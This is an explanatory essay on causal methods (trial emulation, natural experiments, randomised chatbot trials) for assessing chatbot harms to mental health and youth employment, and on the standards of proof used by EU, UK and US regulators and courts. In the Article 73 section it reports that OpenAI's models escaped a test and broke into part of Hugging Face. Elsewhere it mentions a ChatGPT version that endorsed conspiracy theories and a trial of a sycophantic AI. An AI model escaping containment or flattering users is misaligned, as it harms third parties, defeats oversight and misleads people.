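In three-quarters of the comparisons, double machine learning differed from the experiment by more than chance would explain, though it came closer to the truth than the unadjusted comparison about four times out of five. Small effects were especially hard to recover. If the true risk ratio were 1.05, a 5% increase, a regulator who saw an estimate of 1.24 could treat a minor problem as a serious one.

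Gordon and colleagues think the errors came more from the data than from the models. Facebook holds an auction each time it has room for an ad, and the outcome depends on the rival bids and on what the system predicts about the user at that moment. Facebook does not usually keep these details, because storing them for billions of auctions a day would be very expensive. The 5,000 variables described the users well but did not fully explain why one user saw the ad and a similar user did not.

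These figures do not measure the bias in studies of chatbots, because ad systems deliberately target people who are likely to respond, whereas people decide for themselves to use a chatbot. But adjusted estimates for chatbots could easily differ from experimental results too. A provider may know a person's device, subscription and every message of the past year, and still not know that the person opened the app tonight because of a quarrel.

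### Imitating drug trials with insurance records

Medical researchers have had more success, partly because they plan the comparison more carefully. In target trial emulation, they first write a protocol for the trial they would have liked to run, specifying its entry rules, treatments, starting date and outcome. They then follow it as closely as the records allow.

The choice of starting date can bias a comparison. Suppose an analyst counts as a heavy user anyone who used a chatbot heavily for at least six months of a given year. People who had an episode in February and then closed their accounts can never qualify, so heavy use looks safer than it is. A target trial emulation would instead enrol people on the day they open an account, classify them by their first month of use and count episodes only after that month. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial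 emulation and randomised controlled trials*, describe a Swedish study that emulated a trial called IDEAL. Both the emulation and the trial found that the two treatment strategies led to similar death rates, while conventional analyses with timing errors reversed the association.

*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the largest planned test, RCT-DUPLICATE. The team emulated 32 drug trials with American insurance claims, matching patients on more than 100 characteristics and registering each protocol before the analysis. They deliberately made the test favourable by choosing trials whose treatments, outcomes and main confounders were visible in claims data. The trial and database results had a correlation of 0.82, and 66% of the database estimates fell within the corresponding trial's 95% confidence interval.

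Individual pairs show what adjustment can and cannot do. The figures below are hazard ratios, which compare the rate of bad outcomes on the drug with the rate on the alternative.

| Trial | Trial result | Database, adjusted | Database, less adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes) | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| SAVOR-TIMI (diabetes) | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| IMPACT (lung disease) | 0.85 | 1.13 | 1.22 |

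Adjustment removed most of the bias for LEADER but not for SAVOR-TIMI, where a drug that made no difference in the trial still seemed to prevent harm. The trial had compared the drug with a placebo, but the team had to compare it with a much cheaper class of drug. Wang and Schneeweiss expected confounding by income and social position, which insurance claims record poorly.

IMPACT failed for another reason. It required patients to stop their usual medicine when they entered the trial, which can temporarily increase bad outcomes, and routine care has no equivalent step. Duke-Margolis' *FDA Webinar on the RCT DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) calls this design a "take-away-what-works" trial. The database study and the trial therefore measured different effects, so their results could differ without either being wrong.

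The team sorted the pairs by how closely each emulation had followed its trial. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 close emulations and 0.53 for the other 16. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, a later exploratory analysis of the same project, supports the view that much of the disagreement came from differences in design. But the team sorted the pairs after seeing the results, and correlations from small numbers of trials are unstable. Removing one or two unusual pairs from the full set moved its correlation to anywhere between 0.44 and 0.86.

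RCT-DUPLICATE also included 35 control outcomes for which the researchers knew roughly what to expect, and 29 of them came out as expected. Of the six emulations with an unexpected control result, five agreed well with their trials. A failed control is a reason to suspect the main estimate, but it does not prove that the estimate is wrong.

Broader collections of studies give less favourable results. Wang, Tang and colleagues found 106 pairs of emulations and trials in the literature, whose results had a correlation of 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 close emulations. The two kinds of study gave almost the same answer on average, but individual emulations erred in both directions. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* found the same pattern in 29 earlier reviews. The typical observational estimate was 0.92 times the trial's, yet 43.2%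 of the comparisons showed a difference that was extreme by the study's definition. Accuracy on average is of little help to a regulator, who usually has to judge one product.

It is also unclear how far this record applies to chatbots. Of the 106 pairs, 99 concerned drugs. Wang and colleagues excluded behavioural and educational interventions because these are hard to standardise or to measure accurately in everyday settings, and chatbot use has the same problems.

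### What experiments miss

One problem with a trial of heavy chatbot use is that serious harms are rare, so it would need many participants. In the earlier example, 150 of every 100,000 light users and 300 of every 100,000 heavy users were in crisis. A trial would need about 31,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting even this doubling, and more than two million if heavy use raised the risk by only a tenth. The chatbot trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981. Asterisk's *In Praise of Observational Evidence* argues for observational data because it can provide larger samples, and gives the example of Pierre-Simon Laplace, who compared births in Paris and London more than 200 years ago. With over 1.93 million records, he could detect a difference of 0.3%, which few randomised trials could do today.

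People who volunteer for a trial may also differ from those most at risk. Someone who confides in a chatbot late at night may not want researchers to follow them for a year. Random assignment makes the groups in a trial comparable with each other, but not with the people who declined to take part. Dimmery and Munger add that every trial tests one version of a treatment, in one place, at one time. No sampling method can include versions that a company has not yet released.

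The most direct experiment would be unethical, because it would assign distressed teenagers to months of heavy use to see whether they become depressed. Researchers can ask heavy users to cut down instead, but Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, explain why stopping may not reverse the effects of starting. If long-time users of the language app Duolingo gave it up for a week, they would remain about as fluent as before, but this wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing. Short trials can even show the opposite of the long-term effect. Smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial would make smoking look good for them.

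Trials of individuals also miss effects that spread between people. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare such trials to an experiment on a power grid. If researchers raise demand at a few substations, the rest of the grid compensates and nothing happens. If they raise it at many, the whole grid fails, including the substations in the control group. The two groups look alike in both cases, so the experiment seems to show that demand does not matter.

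The earlier example of interference between pupils shows how large this error can be. Half the pupils in a school used chatbots heavily, which added three percentage points to their own risk and two points to everyone's. A trial that randomised pupils within the school would measure only the three points, which suggests an average harm of 1.5 points per pupil. A trial that compared whole schools with and without heavy use would measure the true average of 3.5 points. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no social media trial that has assigned whole networks of friends and family together.

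### Rollouts, outages and other accidents

In a natural experiment, something outside the researcher's control changes who receives a treatment, for reasons that seem unrelated to the outcome. Technology companies often create one when they release a product in some places before others. Suppose a company releases a chatbot in Region A in January and in Region B in July. Over the first half of the year, the rate of depressive episodes rises from 5.0% to 6.2% in A and from 4.0% to 4.7% in B. Subtracting B's increase from A's gives an estimated effect of 0.5 percentage points.

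The subtraction removes any fixed difference between the regions, recorded or not. But it assumes parallel trends, meaning that A would have risen by the same 0.7 points as B if the chatbot had not arrived. Records from earlier years can show whether the regions followed similar trends then, but not how A would have changed that spring without the chatbot. The assumption fails if the company launched first where demand for emotional support was already growing. The comparison also ends in July, when B gets the chatbot too.

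Outages are shorter and harder to predict. If a chatbot fails for six hours, a researcher could compare calls to crisis lines during those hours with calls at the same time in other weeks. This assumes that the outage and the calls have no common cause, but a frightening news event could both overload the chatbot and upset people. It also assumes that nothing else important failed, but a fault at a data centre may also take down messaging apps and clinics' booking systems. And the comparison shows how people cope when the chatbot suddenly disappears, which may have little to do with the effect of using it for a year.

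Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that studies based on the spread of internet access or social media find harm fairly consistently, while randomised trials conflict with one another and with those studies. They suggest that individual trials miss slow and collective effects. Another possible explanation, which they acknowledge, is that the spread of access was less random than it looked, since access tends to arrive earlier in richer areas. They also note that a new technology may affect an outcome by routes other than the one under study.

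A natural experiment is more convincing when researchers can check it against many years of earlier data. Imbens and Xu cite a survey of Massachusetts lottery players that related prize size to later earnings. Even here the groups differed beforehand, probably because some people had bought more tickets or were more willing to answer the survey. But the researchers had six years of earnings data from before the win, and after adjustment the negative controls showed no sign of bias. A health register could allow the same kind of check for chatbots if it covered people's mental health for several years before they opened an account.

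A provider could also randomise the order in which regions receive its next product and publish the probabilities, so that researchers would not have to guess how the order was chosen. The release would take no longer, and comparing regions would show effects on people who never open the app as well as on those who do. With only a dozen regions, however, the estimate would be imprecise, and the comparison would be possible only until the final region received the product.

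## What studies of AI use have found on depression and jobs

Americans who use AI every day report more symptoms of depression than those who use it less. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analysed an online survey that 20,847 adults completed in April and May 2025. The survey included the PHQ-9, a nine-question scale of depressive symptoms scored from 0 to 27, where 10 or more means at least moderate depression. Of those who used AI at least daily, 32.0% scored 10 or more, compared with 25.9% of the others.

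Daily users were younger, richer, better educated and more often male, so the researchers adjusted for these differences and for ethnicity and type of area. After adjustment, people who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.62). People who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher (0.35 to 1.37), so the heaviest users did not have the most symptoms. Also adjusting for social media use hardly changed these figures.

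An analyst can read the 1.08 points as an effect of AI only by using a diagram with no arrow from symptoms to use and no hidden cause of both. The survey asked about use and symptoms on the same occasion, so it cannot rule out an arrow from symptoms to use. Perlis and colleagues say their results are "equally consistent with greater depressive symptoms precipitating greater AI use". They also had no record of earlier psychiatric diagnoses, so they could not adjust for them. The adjusted odds ratio for moderate depression was 1.29, or a risk ratio of roughly 1.2. This gives an E-value of only about 1.7, which means a hidden cause could explain the association if it were linked to both AI use and depression by risk ratios of about 1.7 each.

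About a third of the daily users in the sample had symptoms at a level where doctors usually consider treatment. This is true whatever arrows the causal diagram contains. A company that designs a chatbot for daily use should plan for such users, whether or not its product made them ill.

In the same survey, personal use of AI was associated with more depressive symptoms, but use for work or school was not. Lee (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) use and depressive symptoms*, objects that "personal use" combines at least three activities, which are solving practical problems, asking for advice and seeking company. Lee predicts that seeking company will have the strongest link with depression, particularly where it replaces human contact. *Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, only partly supports this prediction. Overall frequency of use had no association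 with depressive symptoms, but searching for information was associated with fewer symptoms and chatting for company with more. Yet using AI for writing help or programming was linked to symptoms at least as strongly as chatting for company was. Students who are behind with their work might both feel low and ask for help with essays.

### An emulated trial by the same group

The same researchers (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) then used repeated surveys in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* to measure AI use before the outcome. They started with 19,099 adults, of whom 15.0% used AI several times a week or more, and had follow-up data for 3,109. The change in PHQ-9 scores was 0.18 points lower among frequent users than among other people, with a confidence interval from −0.94 to 0.59. They concluded that AI use is unlikely to increase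 depressive symptoms in most US adults.

This analysis needs a diagram with separate variables for earlier and later symptoms. Earlier symptoms may affect both AI use and later symptoms, but the survey measured them, so the analyst can adjust for them. This deals with the problem in the single survey that depression may lead to AI use. An unmeasured cause could still affect both use and later symptoms. For example, someone who loses a job might start using AI to write applications and become depressed over the following months because of the job loss.

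The two results do not contradict each other, and together they still leave the effect open. Frequent users at the start of the emulated trial may already have been using AI for months. If AI had raised their symptoms in that time, the increase would be part of their first score. The following scores are invented:

| Invented data, average PHQ-9 score | Before anyone used AI | First survey | Second survey |
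|---|---|---|---|
| AI raises symptoms early on: frequent users | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| AI raises symptoms early on: others | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| AI has no effect: frequent users | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| AI has no effect: others | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The surveys supply only the last two columns, which are the same in both cases. A single survey shows a gap of one point, while a comparison of changes shows none. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* quotes the researchers' view that earlier findings may have come from confounding. That is plausible, but an early effect that then levelled off would produce the same results. Only the first column, which the surveys lack, could distinguish the two explanations, and this is another reason to survey people on the day they open an account.

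Because 84% of participants did not return, the diagram needs another variable for whether a person returned. Most people who leave an online panel probably do so for reasons unrelated to AI, and losing them only makes the estimate less precise. But if frequent use and worsening depression both made people less likely to return, the comparison would be biased. Even a true difference of 1.2 points among the people who did not return would bring the average for everyone to about 1 point, close to the gap in the single survey. Weighting the people who returned can correct for recorded reasons for leaving, but not for a depressive episode that began after the first survey.

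The data cover less than seven months, from June 2024 to January 2025, so they do not include later models such as the April 2025 version of ChatGPT that endorsed users' conspiracy theories.

An average over all adults can also hide severe harm to a few. Suppose frequent AI use raised the scores of 5% of frequent users by 10 points, enough to take someone from no symptoms to moderate depression, and didn't affect anyone else. Frequent users' average score would rise by 0.5 points, which is within the study's confidence interval. If 15% of the returners were frequent users, as at the start, about 23 people would have been harmed. A harm that affected one frequent user in a thousand would probably not appear in the sample.

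Perlis and colleagues looked for vulnerable groups using causal forests, a machine-learning method that searches for kinds of people for whom an effect is unusually large or small. They found no significant variation in the effect (p = 0.81). But the method can only search among traits in the data, and a small group provides little data. They say their study cannot exclude harm to vulnerable people.

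Research on those people is at an earlier stage. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed people only once about psychosis risk and their use of AI, so the order of events is again unknown. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a literature review, treats dependency and the displacement of human contact as documented for some subgroups but not yet quantified as causal effects in the population. Psychiatric records could help to find such patients, but a note about a chatbot usually reflects what the patient mentioned or the clinician asked. Like incident reports, these notes also don't count the people who used chatbots without harm.

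### Trials that assign what the chatbot does

In their trial, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomised only the mode and topic of conversation, and they measured loneliness and dependence on the chatbot but not depression. People given personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, though Fang and colleagues again compared them at equal daily minutes of use. They first measured dependence after a week of use, so their adjusted results leave out any dependence that formed in that week.

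A larger trial did measure depression. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to chat with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the model's internal activity to set its warmth at one of five levels, from avoiding any relationship with the user to claiming feelings and experiences of its own. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional matters or British politics. The main outcome for mental health combined scales of depression, anxiety and well-being.

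The warmer models made people sadder to end the conversations and more interested in having AI companionship in future. They had no detectable effect on mental health compared with the colder models (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05). Emotional conversations left people with slightly worse mental health than political ones did, by 0.06 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.11). In the American survey, 0.06 standard deviations of PHQ-9 scores would be about 0.4 points.

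This last result could mean that political conversations did good rather than that emotional ones did harm. To find out, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once. People who had emotional conversations fared no differently from that group, while political conversations seemed to improve mental health. But the researchers did not randomise who joined which study. Adding a hidden cause of AI use to a causal diagram would therefore undermine the claim that emotional talk was a missed opportunity rather than a harm, but not the finding that the two topics had different effects.

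In another trial, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people for three weeks to an AI that affirmed their views, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. Those assigned the affirming AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those assigned the neutral one. People with the affirming AI did not spend less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 54.6% of participants chose the affirming AI from the three. Usage data would therefore mix the effects of affirmation with the effects of whatever leads people to prefer it.

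### Giving up AI for two weeks

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people stop using the AI they already use, which none of the comparisons above shows. It randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. A browser extension blocked 36 sites and checked for messages sent from other devices. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Their emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly, but the study's sample was planned to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller effect on mood.

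Randomisation made the two groups comparable at the start, but they may have become less so by the end because more people dropped out of one than the other. In the two-week group, 85.9% completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% in the one-day group. Money may explain part of the difference, since people could earn $80 for two weeks without AI but $5.71 for one day. The trial also admitted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of those most dependent on it.

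Participants who had held an account for longer benefited more from giving up AI, but those who had used it for more minutes a day did not benefit more. Neither comparison was randomized, because participants had chosen how much to use AI before the trial. People who opened accounts early may differ from later users in many ways, so the first result does not show that loneliness builds up with years of use.

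The trial by Zhao and colleagues strengthens one arrow in a disputed diagram by providing experimental evidence that AI use can reduce human contact, at least among people who mostly use it for practical tasks. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) had followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, by way of less contact with people. But only 439 of its 1,182 participants returned, and people who were already withdrawing from others might have turned to companions for that reason. The evidence for the next arrow, from human contact to loneliness, is still observational in both studies. Participants in the trial who socialised more after a week without AI were less lonely at the end, but nobody randomised how much they socialised.

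Even an accurate trial average may not apply to the people in a provider's logs, because those people chose to use the AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked participants whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then assigned one at random for a five-minute conversation. Participants rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had said they preferred the AI. The study measured these ratings, not health. But if effects on health vary in the same way, a trial that gives a chatbot to everyone would understate its benefits for those who seek one out. It could also understate the harms, if the people most drawn to chatbots are also the most easily hurt by them.

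The kind of chatbot also matters. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled studies of chatbots that deliver structured therapy and found that they reduced depressive symptoms by 0.40 standard deviations (0.17 to 0.62). *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) found that students' loneliness fell faster with an app designed to improve well-being than without it. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people became less lonely without general AI assistants. These two findings can both be true because the trials tested different kinds of AI.

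General chatbots might still relieve depression. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* reports a small trial comparing a therapy chatbot with ChatGPT. PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.7 points in the therapy-chatbot group and 2.5 in the ChatGPT group, both short of the 3.3 points clinicians commonly regard as meaningful. These are changes within each group, and people who join a trial when they feel low often improve anyway. Even so, a regulator has no basis for assuming that heavy use never prevents an episode, which is the assumption behind the lower bound of zero in the invented example.

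### Young workers in exposed occupations

Studies of employment face the same problems, but the treatment is usually an occupation's exposure to AI. Researchers can measure exposure by judging how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or speed up, or by counting how often those tasks appear in a provider's chatbot logs. The second measure is closer to how people use AI, but employment may itself affect it. If an office stops hiring juniors, the remaining staff may use a chatbot to cover the work, which adds an arrow from employment to measured exposure in the causal diagram.

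Findings from three countries differ. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026).

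The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Hiring can fall for a long time before total headcount does, because most workers in any year are already in their jobs. An employment gap between occupations can also appear when workers move from one to another. Suppose that exposed and unexposed occupations each employ 1,000 young people, and that 100 move from exposed to unexposed occupations. Exposed occupations then employ 900 young people, 18% fewer than the 1,100 in unexposed ones, although nobody is out of work. The treatment has changed the comparison group, as in the example of pupils whose friends used chatbots.

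The main dispute is over what else happened when ChatGPT was released. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and many technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Comparing exposed with unexposed jobs would remove the influence of these events if they had reduced hiring equally in every occupation. But software companies were among those that had expanded most, and programming is among the most exposed occupations. The diagram therefore needs arrows from industry to both exposure and hiring. Comparing occupations within the same company blocks only part of this path, because a company that needs to save money might cut junior programmers before junior receptionists for reasons unrelated to AI.

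The Canadian result shows that something besides AI exposure reduced youth hiring, but it does not rule out an effect from AI. If hiring fell by 10% in unexposed jobs and 15% in exposed ones, a common cause could account for 10 points of the fall in exposed jobs and AI for the other five, or a common cause could account for all 15 by affecting exposed jobs more. Whichever diagram is right, young people in the American and French data fared worse in exposed occupations than in others, which may be enough reason to help them find work. Records of when each company began to use AI would help determine whether AI caused the gap, because a fall in junior hiring that started earlier must have had another cause, unless the company was already cutting back in anticipation of AI.

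## What regulators accept as proof, and how much proof an action needs

The law often lets an authority act before anyone has identified a causal effect. The amount of evidence required depends on the action. Forcing a company to report an injury requires much less evidence than taking a product off the market.

### Reporting a serious incident

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, including those that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to someone's health. The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 73* page. A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship,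 and within 10 days.

Nobody could emulate a trial in 15 days, so a report can only start an inquiry. The provider must then investigate, and before it has told the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This restriction matters for a company that updates its model every few weeks, because an update can remove the version that caused the harm.

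The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) uses a but-for test for the causal link, under which a malfunction caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The Commission adds in brackets that the test is also met if the harm would "reasonably likely" or more probably not have happened, but these are two different thresholds. Indirect causes count too, as when a system misreads a scan and a doctor relying on that reading gives the wrong treatment.

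This test compares a system that went wrong with the same system working properly, while the chatbot diagram compares heavy use with light use. The Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. If a chatbot works as its designers intended and keeps a lonely person talking until three every morning, there may be no incident to report, even if the person becomes depressed. A chatbot that unexpectedly told someone to stop taking their medication would fit the definition better, since the draft lists unexpected behaviour among its examples. The draft also counts a psychological disease as serious harm if it impairs day-to-day functioning.

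Article 73 probably doesn't cover most general chatbots. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, lists the uses that can make a system high-risk, such as education, employment and access to essential services, but confiding in a chatbot is not among them. A separate article of the act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, but the draft guidance does not cover that duty. OpenAI filed such a report after its models escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the act required a report of that incident but may not require one for future incidents.

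Sources give different dates for when Article 73 starts to apply. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), the notice that invited comments on the draft, gave August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, an unofficial copy of the law, gives 2 August 2026. Latvijas Banka gives 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed use and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The dates differ because the amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems to the later dates but did not postpone Article 73. The reporting duty therefore seems to be in force but to apply to almost nothing. Most systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin will be exempt from them unless their design changes significantly. The Commission was due to issue its guidance by August 2025, but Latvijas Banka still listed it as a draft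 after the July 2026 amendments.

Makers of medical devices face a lower threshold. Under EU rules quoted in a white paper by the consultancy Emergo by UL (2024), a manufacturer must report an incident once a causal relationship is "reasonably possible". If an AI system is itself a medical device, its manufacturer reports harm to health under those rules instead of Article 73. The developer of a therapy chatbot that counts as a device would therefore have to report on weaker evidence than the provider of a general chatbot, although more people may confide in the general one.

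### Assessing a risk before anyone is hurt

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services. Article 34 covers "actual or foreseeable" negative effects in several areas, including public health, minors and people's mental well-being, so companies must assess risks even if no injury has occurred. Article 35 requires reasonable and proportionate measures against the risks found, and independent auditors check each year whether the company has complied. These duties begin for ChatGPT in January 2027, although it is unsettled how far they extend to its chat function.

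An effect can be foreseeable without being identified. In the invented example, a provider that knew only that heavy use might cause between 0 and 222 extra depressive episodes could not reasonably call the harm unforeseeable. It would have to weigh the harm's severity and probability, but the act prescribes no statistical method for doing so. A provider could adjust for distress and report zero in its assessment, and an auditor who did not ask for the diagram might accept that figure. Under the act's preamble, companies should use the best available scientific insights and test their assumptions with the groups most affected. An auditor could cite that passage when asking for the diagram, a rival diagram and the range of effects under each.

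The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the act. To do so, it must prove that the company failed in a duty, such as assessing a risk properly, but it does not have to prove that the service made anyone ill.

### Diagrams at NICE and the FDA

Health authorities have judged observational studies for much longer than AI regulators have. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments to pay for. Its 2022 *Real-world evidence framework* recommends designing a non-randomised study to emulate a target trial. Researchers should identify possible confounders systematically, using sources such as earlier studies and expert advice, and set out their causal assumptions, for example in a causal diagram. NICE also recommends using negative controls and calculating how much an unmeasured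 confounder could change the result.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar position in its March 2024 draft guidance, *Real-World Evidence: Considerations Regarding Non-Interventional Studies*. The FDA wants drug companies to discuss such studies with it early, specify the causal relationship they assume, and plan how to handle unmeasured confounding before they see the results.

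Neither NICE nor the FDA requires a company to prove its diagram, but both expect it to have worked out how its results would change if its assumptions were somewhat wrong. NICE sets no general threshold and lets the committee deciding on the treatment judge whether the evidence is good enough. An AI regulator could adopt this practice without new science. But NICE and the FDA mostly see studies from companies that want something from them, such as approval or payment, and so have a reason to supply good data. A chatbot provider already has its users, so it gains nothing by measuring their depression.

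American drug law also shows how one agency can apply several standards to the same product:

| What the FDA does | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Orders a study after approval | A signal of a serious risk, or a need to look for one, that existing reports and monitoring cannot settle |
| Has an adverse reaction listed on the label | Some basis to believe that the drug caused it |
| Has a warning added to the label | Reasonable evidence of a causal association |
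| Approves a drug as effective | Substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations |
| Withdraws approval on safety grounds | A finding that the drug is unsafe, normally after the company has had a chance of a hearing |

Under the regulation on warnings, "a causal relationship need not have been definitely established". The FDA may order a clinical trial only if an observational study would not be enough. These rules do not apply to a general chatbot, but they show that a legal system can permit a warning based on an association that would not support an approval.

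### The average effect and one person's injury

A regulator deciding whether to issue a warning considers the average effect of heavy use, but a court must decide whether the chatbot caused one person's illness before it orders a company to compensate a family. American courts treat these as separate questions and require a claimant to show both that the product can cause the illness and that it did so in this case.

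Courts have sometimes moved from the average to the individual through the risk ratio. If heavy use multiplies risk by RR and never prevents an episode, the share of heavy users' episodes that would not otherwise have happened is:

share caused = (RR − 1) / RR

The share exceeds one half when RR exceeds 2, which is why some courts look for a doubling of risk. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), for example, a federal appeals court held that families who relied on statistics had to show that the morning-sickness drug Bendectin more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

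In Model B, the invented case where heavy use causes all the harm, the risk ratio is 2.02. Heavy use then caused 222 of the heavy users' 440 episodes, or 50.5%, so each heavy user who had an episode could claim, barely, that the chatbot more likely than not caused it. At a risk ratio of 1.5, the share would be a third. That fails a "more probable than not" test but might pass a "reasonably likely" one, so the Commission's choice between its two wordings could determine whether a provider has to report a case.

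Unless we assume that heavy use never prevents an episode, the formula gives only a minimum for the share of heavy users' episodes that heavy use caused. About 218 of the heavy users in Model B would have had an episode as light users. If heavy use protected all of those people, it caused all 440 episodes that occurred. The true share therefore lies between 50.5% and 100%, even though the average effect is known exactly. Sander Greenland and James Robins have criticised courts for ignoring a related problem, which is that an exposure can bring forward an illness that would have come later anyway. A count of extra cases over a long period may miss a person whom the exposure made ill ten years early.

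Facts about an individual can support a causal claim about that person when an average across users cannot. Suppose a chatbot advised a man to stop taking lithium, he stopped the next day, and he relapsed within weeks. The transcript and the pharmacy record would support the claim that the advice caused his relapse, even if the same chatbot had helped most of its users. But the transcript would be poor evidence for limiting everyone's daily use.

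Drug regulators have withdrawn products after a handful of severe reactions. The UK government's *Feasibility Study of Methods and Data to Understand the Impact of Smartphones* (2025) contrasts this with digital technology, where a few grave cases do not lead to withdrawal under present rules. The study was about averages, and it warns against applying its recommendations to individual instances of harm or benefit.

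### What a British government study recommended

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology asked for methods that could produce causal evidence within two to three years. Fourteen academics, led by Amy Orben of the University of Cambridge, finished the work in May 2025, and the department published it on 20 January 2026.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children and young people* (2026) found seven systematic reviews of adolescents' mental health and the time they spend on social media, and rated six of them as critically low in quality. The reviews found a small, consistent association with worse mental health. The report found no reviews of adolescents' mental health and the time they spend on AI chat applications. Individual studies of chatbots have appeared since, but most of the trials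 described in the previous section recruited adults, so a regulator worried about 14-year-olds would still have little evidence.

The academics recommended randomised trials and natural experiments if the government wants causal evidence. They doubted that time spent is the best thing to measure, since what people see and what the activity replaces may matter more. They also said the evidence arrives slowly. Funding can take more than a year to secure and a whole study can take four years or more, while TikTok passed 15 million British users in two years.

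The academics' most useful suggestion for AI was to explore rules that would make technology firms collect and share aggregate results on outcomes such as mood or well-being when they run their usual randomised tests of new versions. Firms would still have to follow up people who quit. Such a test could show that a more flattering version worsens mood, but not whether people would be better off without a chatbot.

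### How long to wait

Orben and J. Nathan Matias proposed a lower threshold in a 2025 paper in *Science*, *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*. They call it "minimum viable evidence", meaning enough evidence of a possible harm to justify starting to test or take protective measures. Their best argument is that demanding causal proof first can be circular. Often the quickest way to learn whether a feature harms people is to change it for some of them and observe the results, but if nobody may change it without proof, nobody can run that test. The obvious objection is that the phrase doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Almost any new technology is correlated with something worrying, and a regulator who acts on every such correlation will waste effort and lose credibility. The proposal is easiest to defend when the first response is a test with an end date, because a false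 alarm then does little damage.

Others want firm causal proof before governments restrict anything. The psychologist Candice Odgers and other researchers have argued that the evidence against social media is weaker than Jonathan Haidt claimed in *The Anxious Generation*. One reason to wait is that societies have repeatedly blamed new media for young people's troubles, and some of the resulting policies did nothing useful. A mistaken restriction also limits children's freedom and can draw attention away from other causes, such as poverty. If it applied to chatbots, it might take away something that a teenager with no therapist relies on.

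But this position rewards a company for avoiding the kind of research that Meta's lawyers allegedly discouraged. Waiting also hurts people if the harm is real. The British academics describe both errors, and doubt that current research can always produce definitive evidence before a technology is deeply embedded in society.

Advocates of precaution would act earlier. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments adopted this principle for the environment, agreeing that where damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The argument is strongest for children, because they go through adolescence only once and a provider can reach millions of them before the first good study appears. The World Health Organization reasoned similarly in 2019, when it advised no screen time for babies and at most an hour a day for children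 aged two to three. It admitted that the evidence was poor, but found no sign that less sedentary screen time would hurt anyone.

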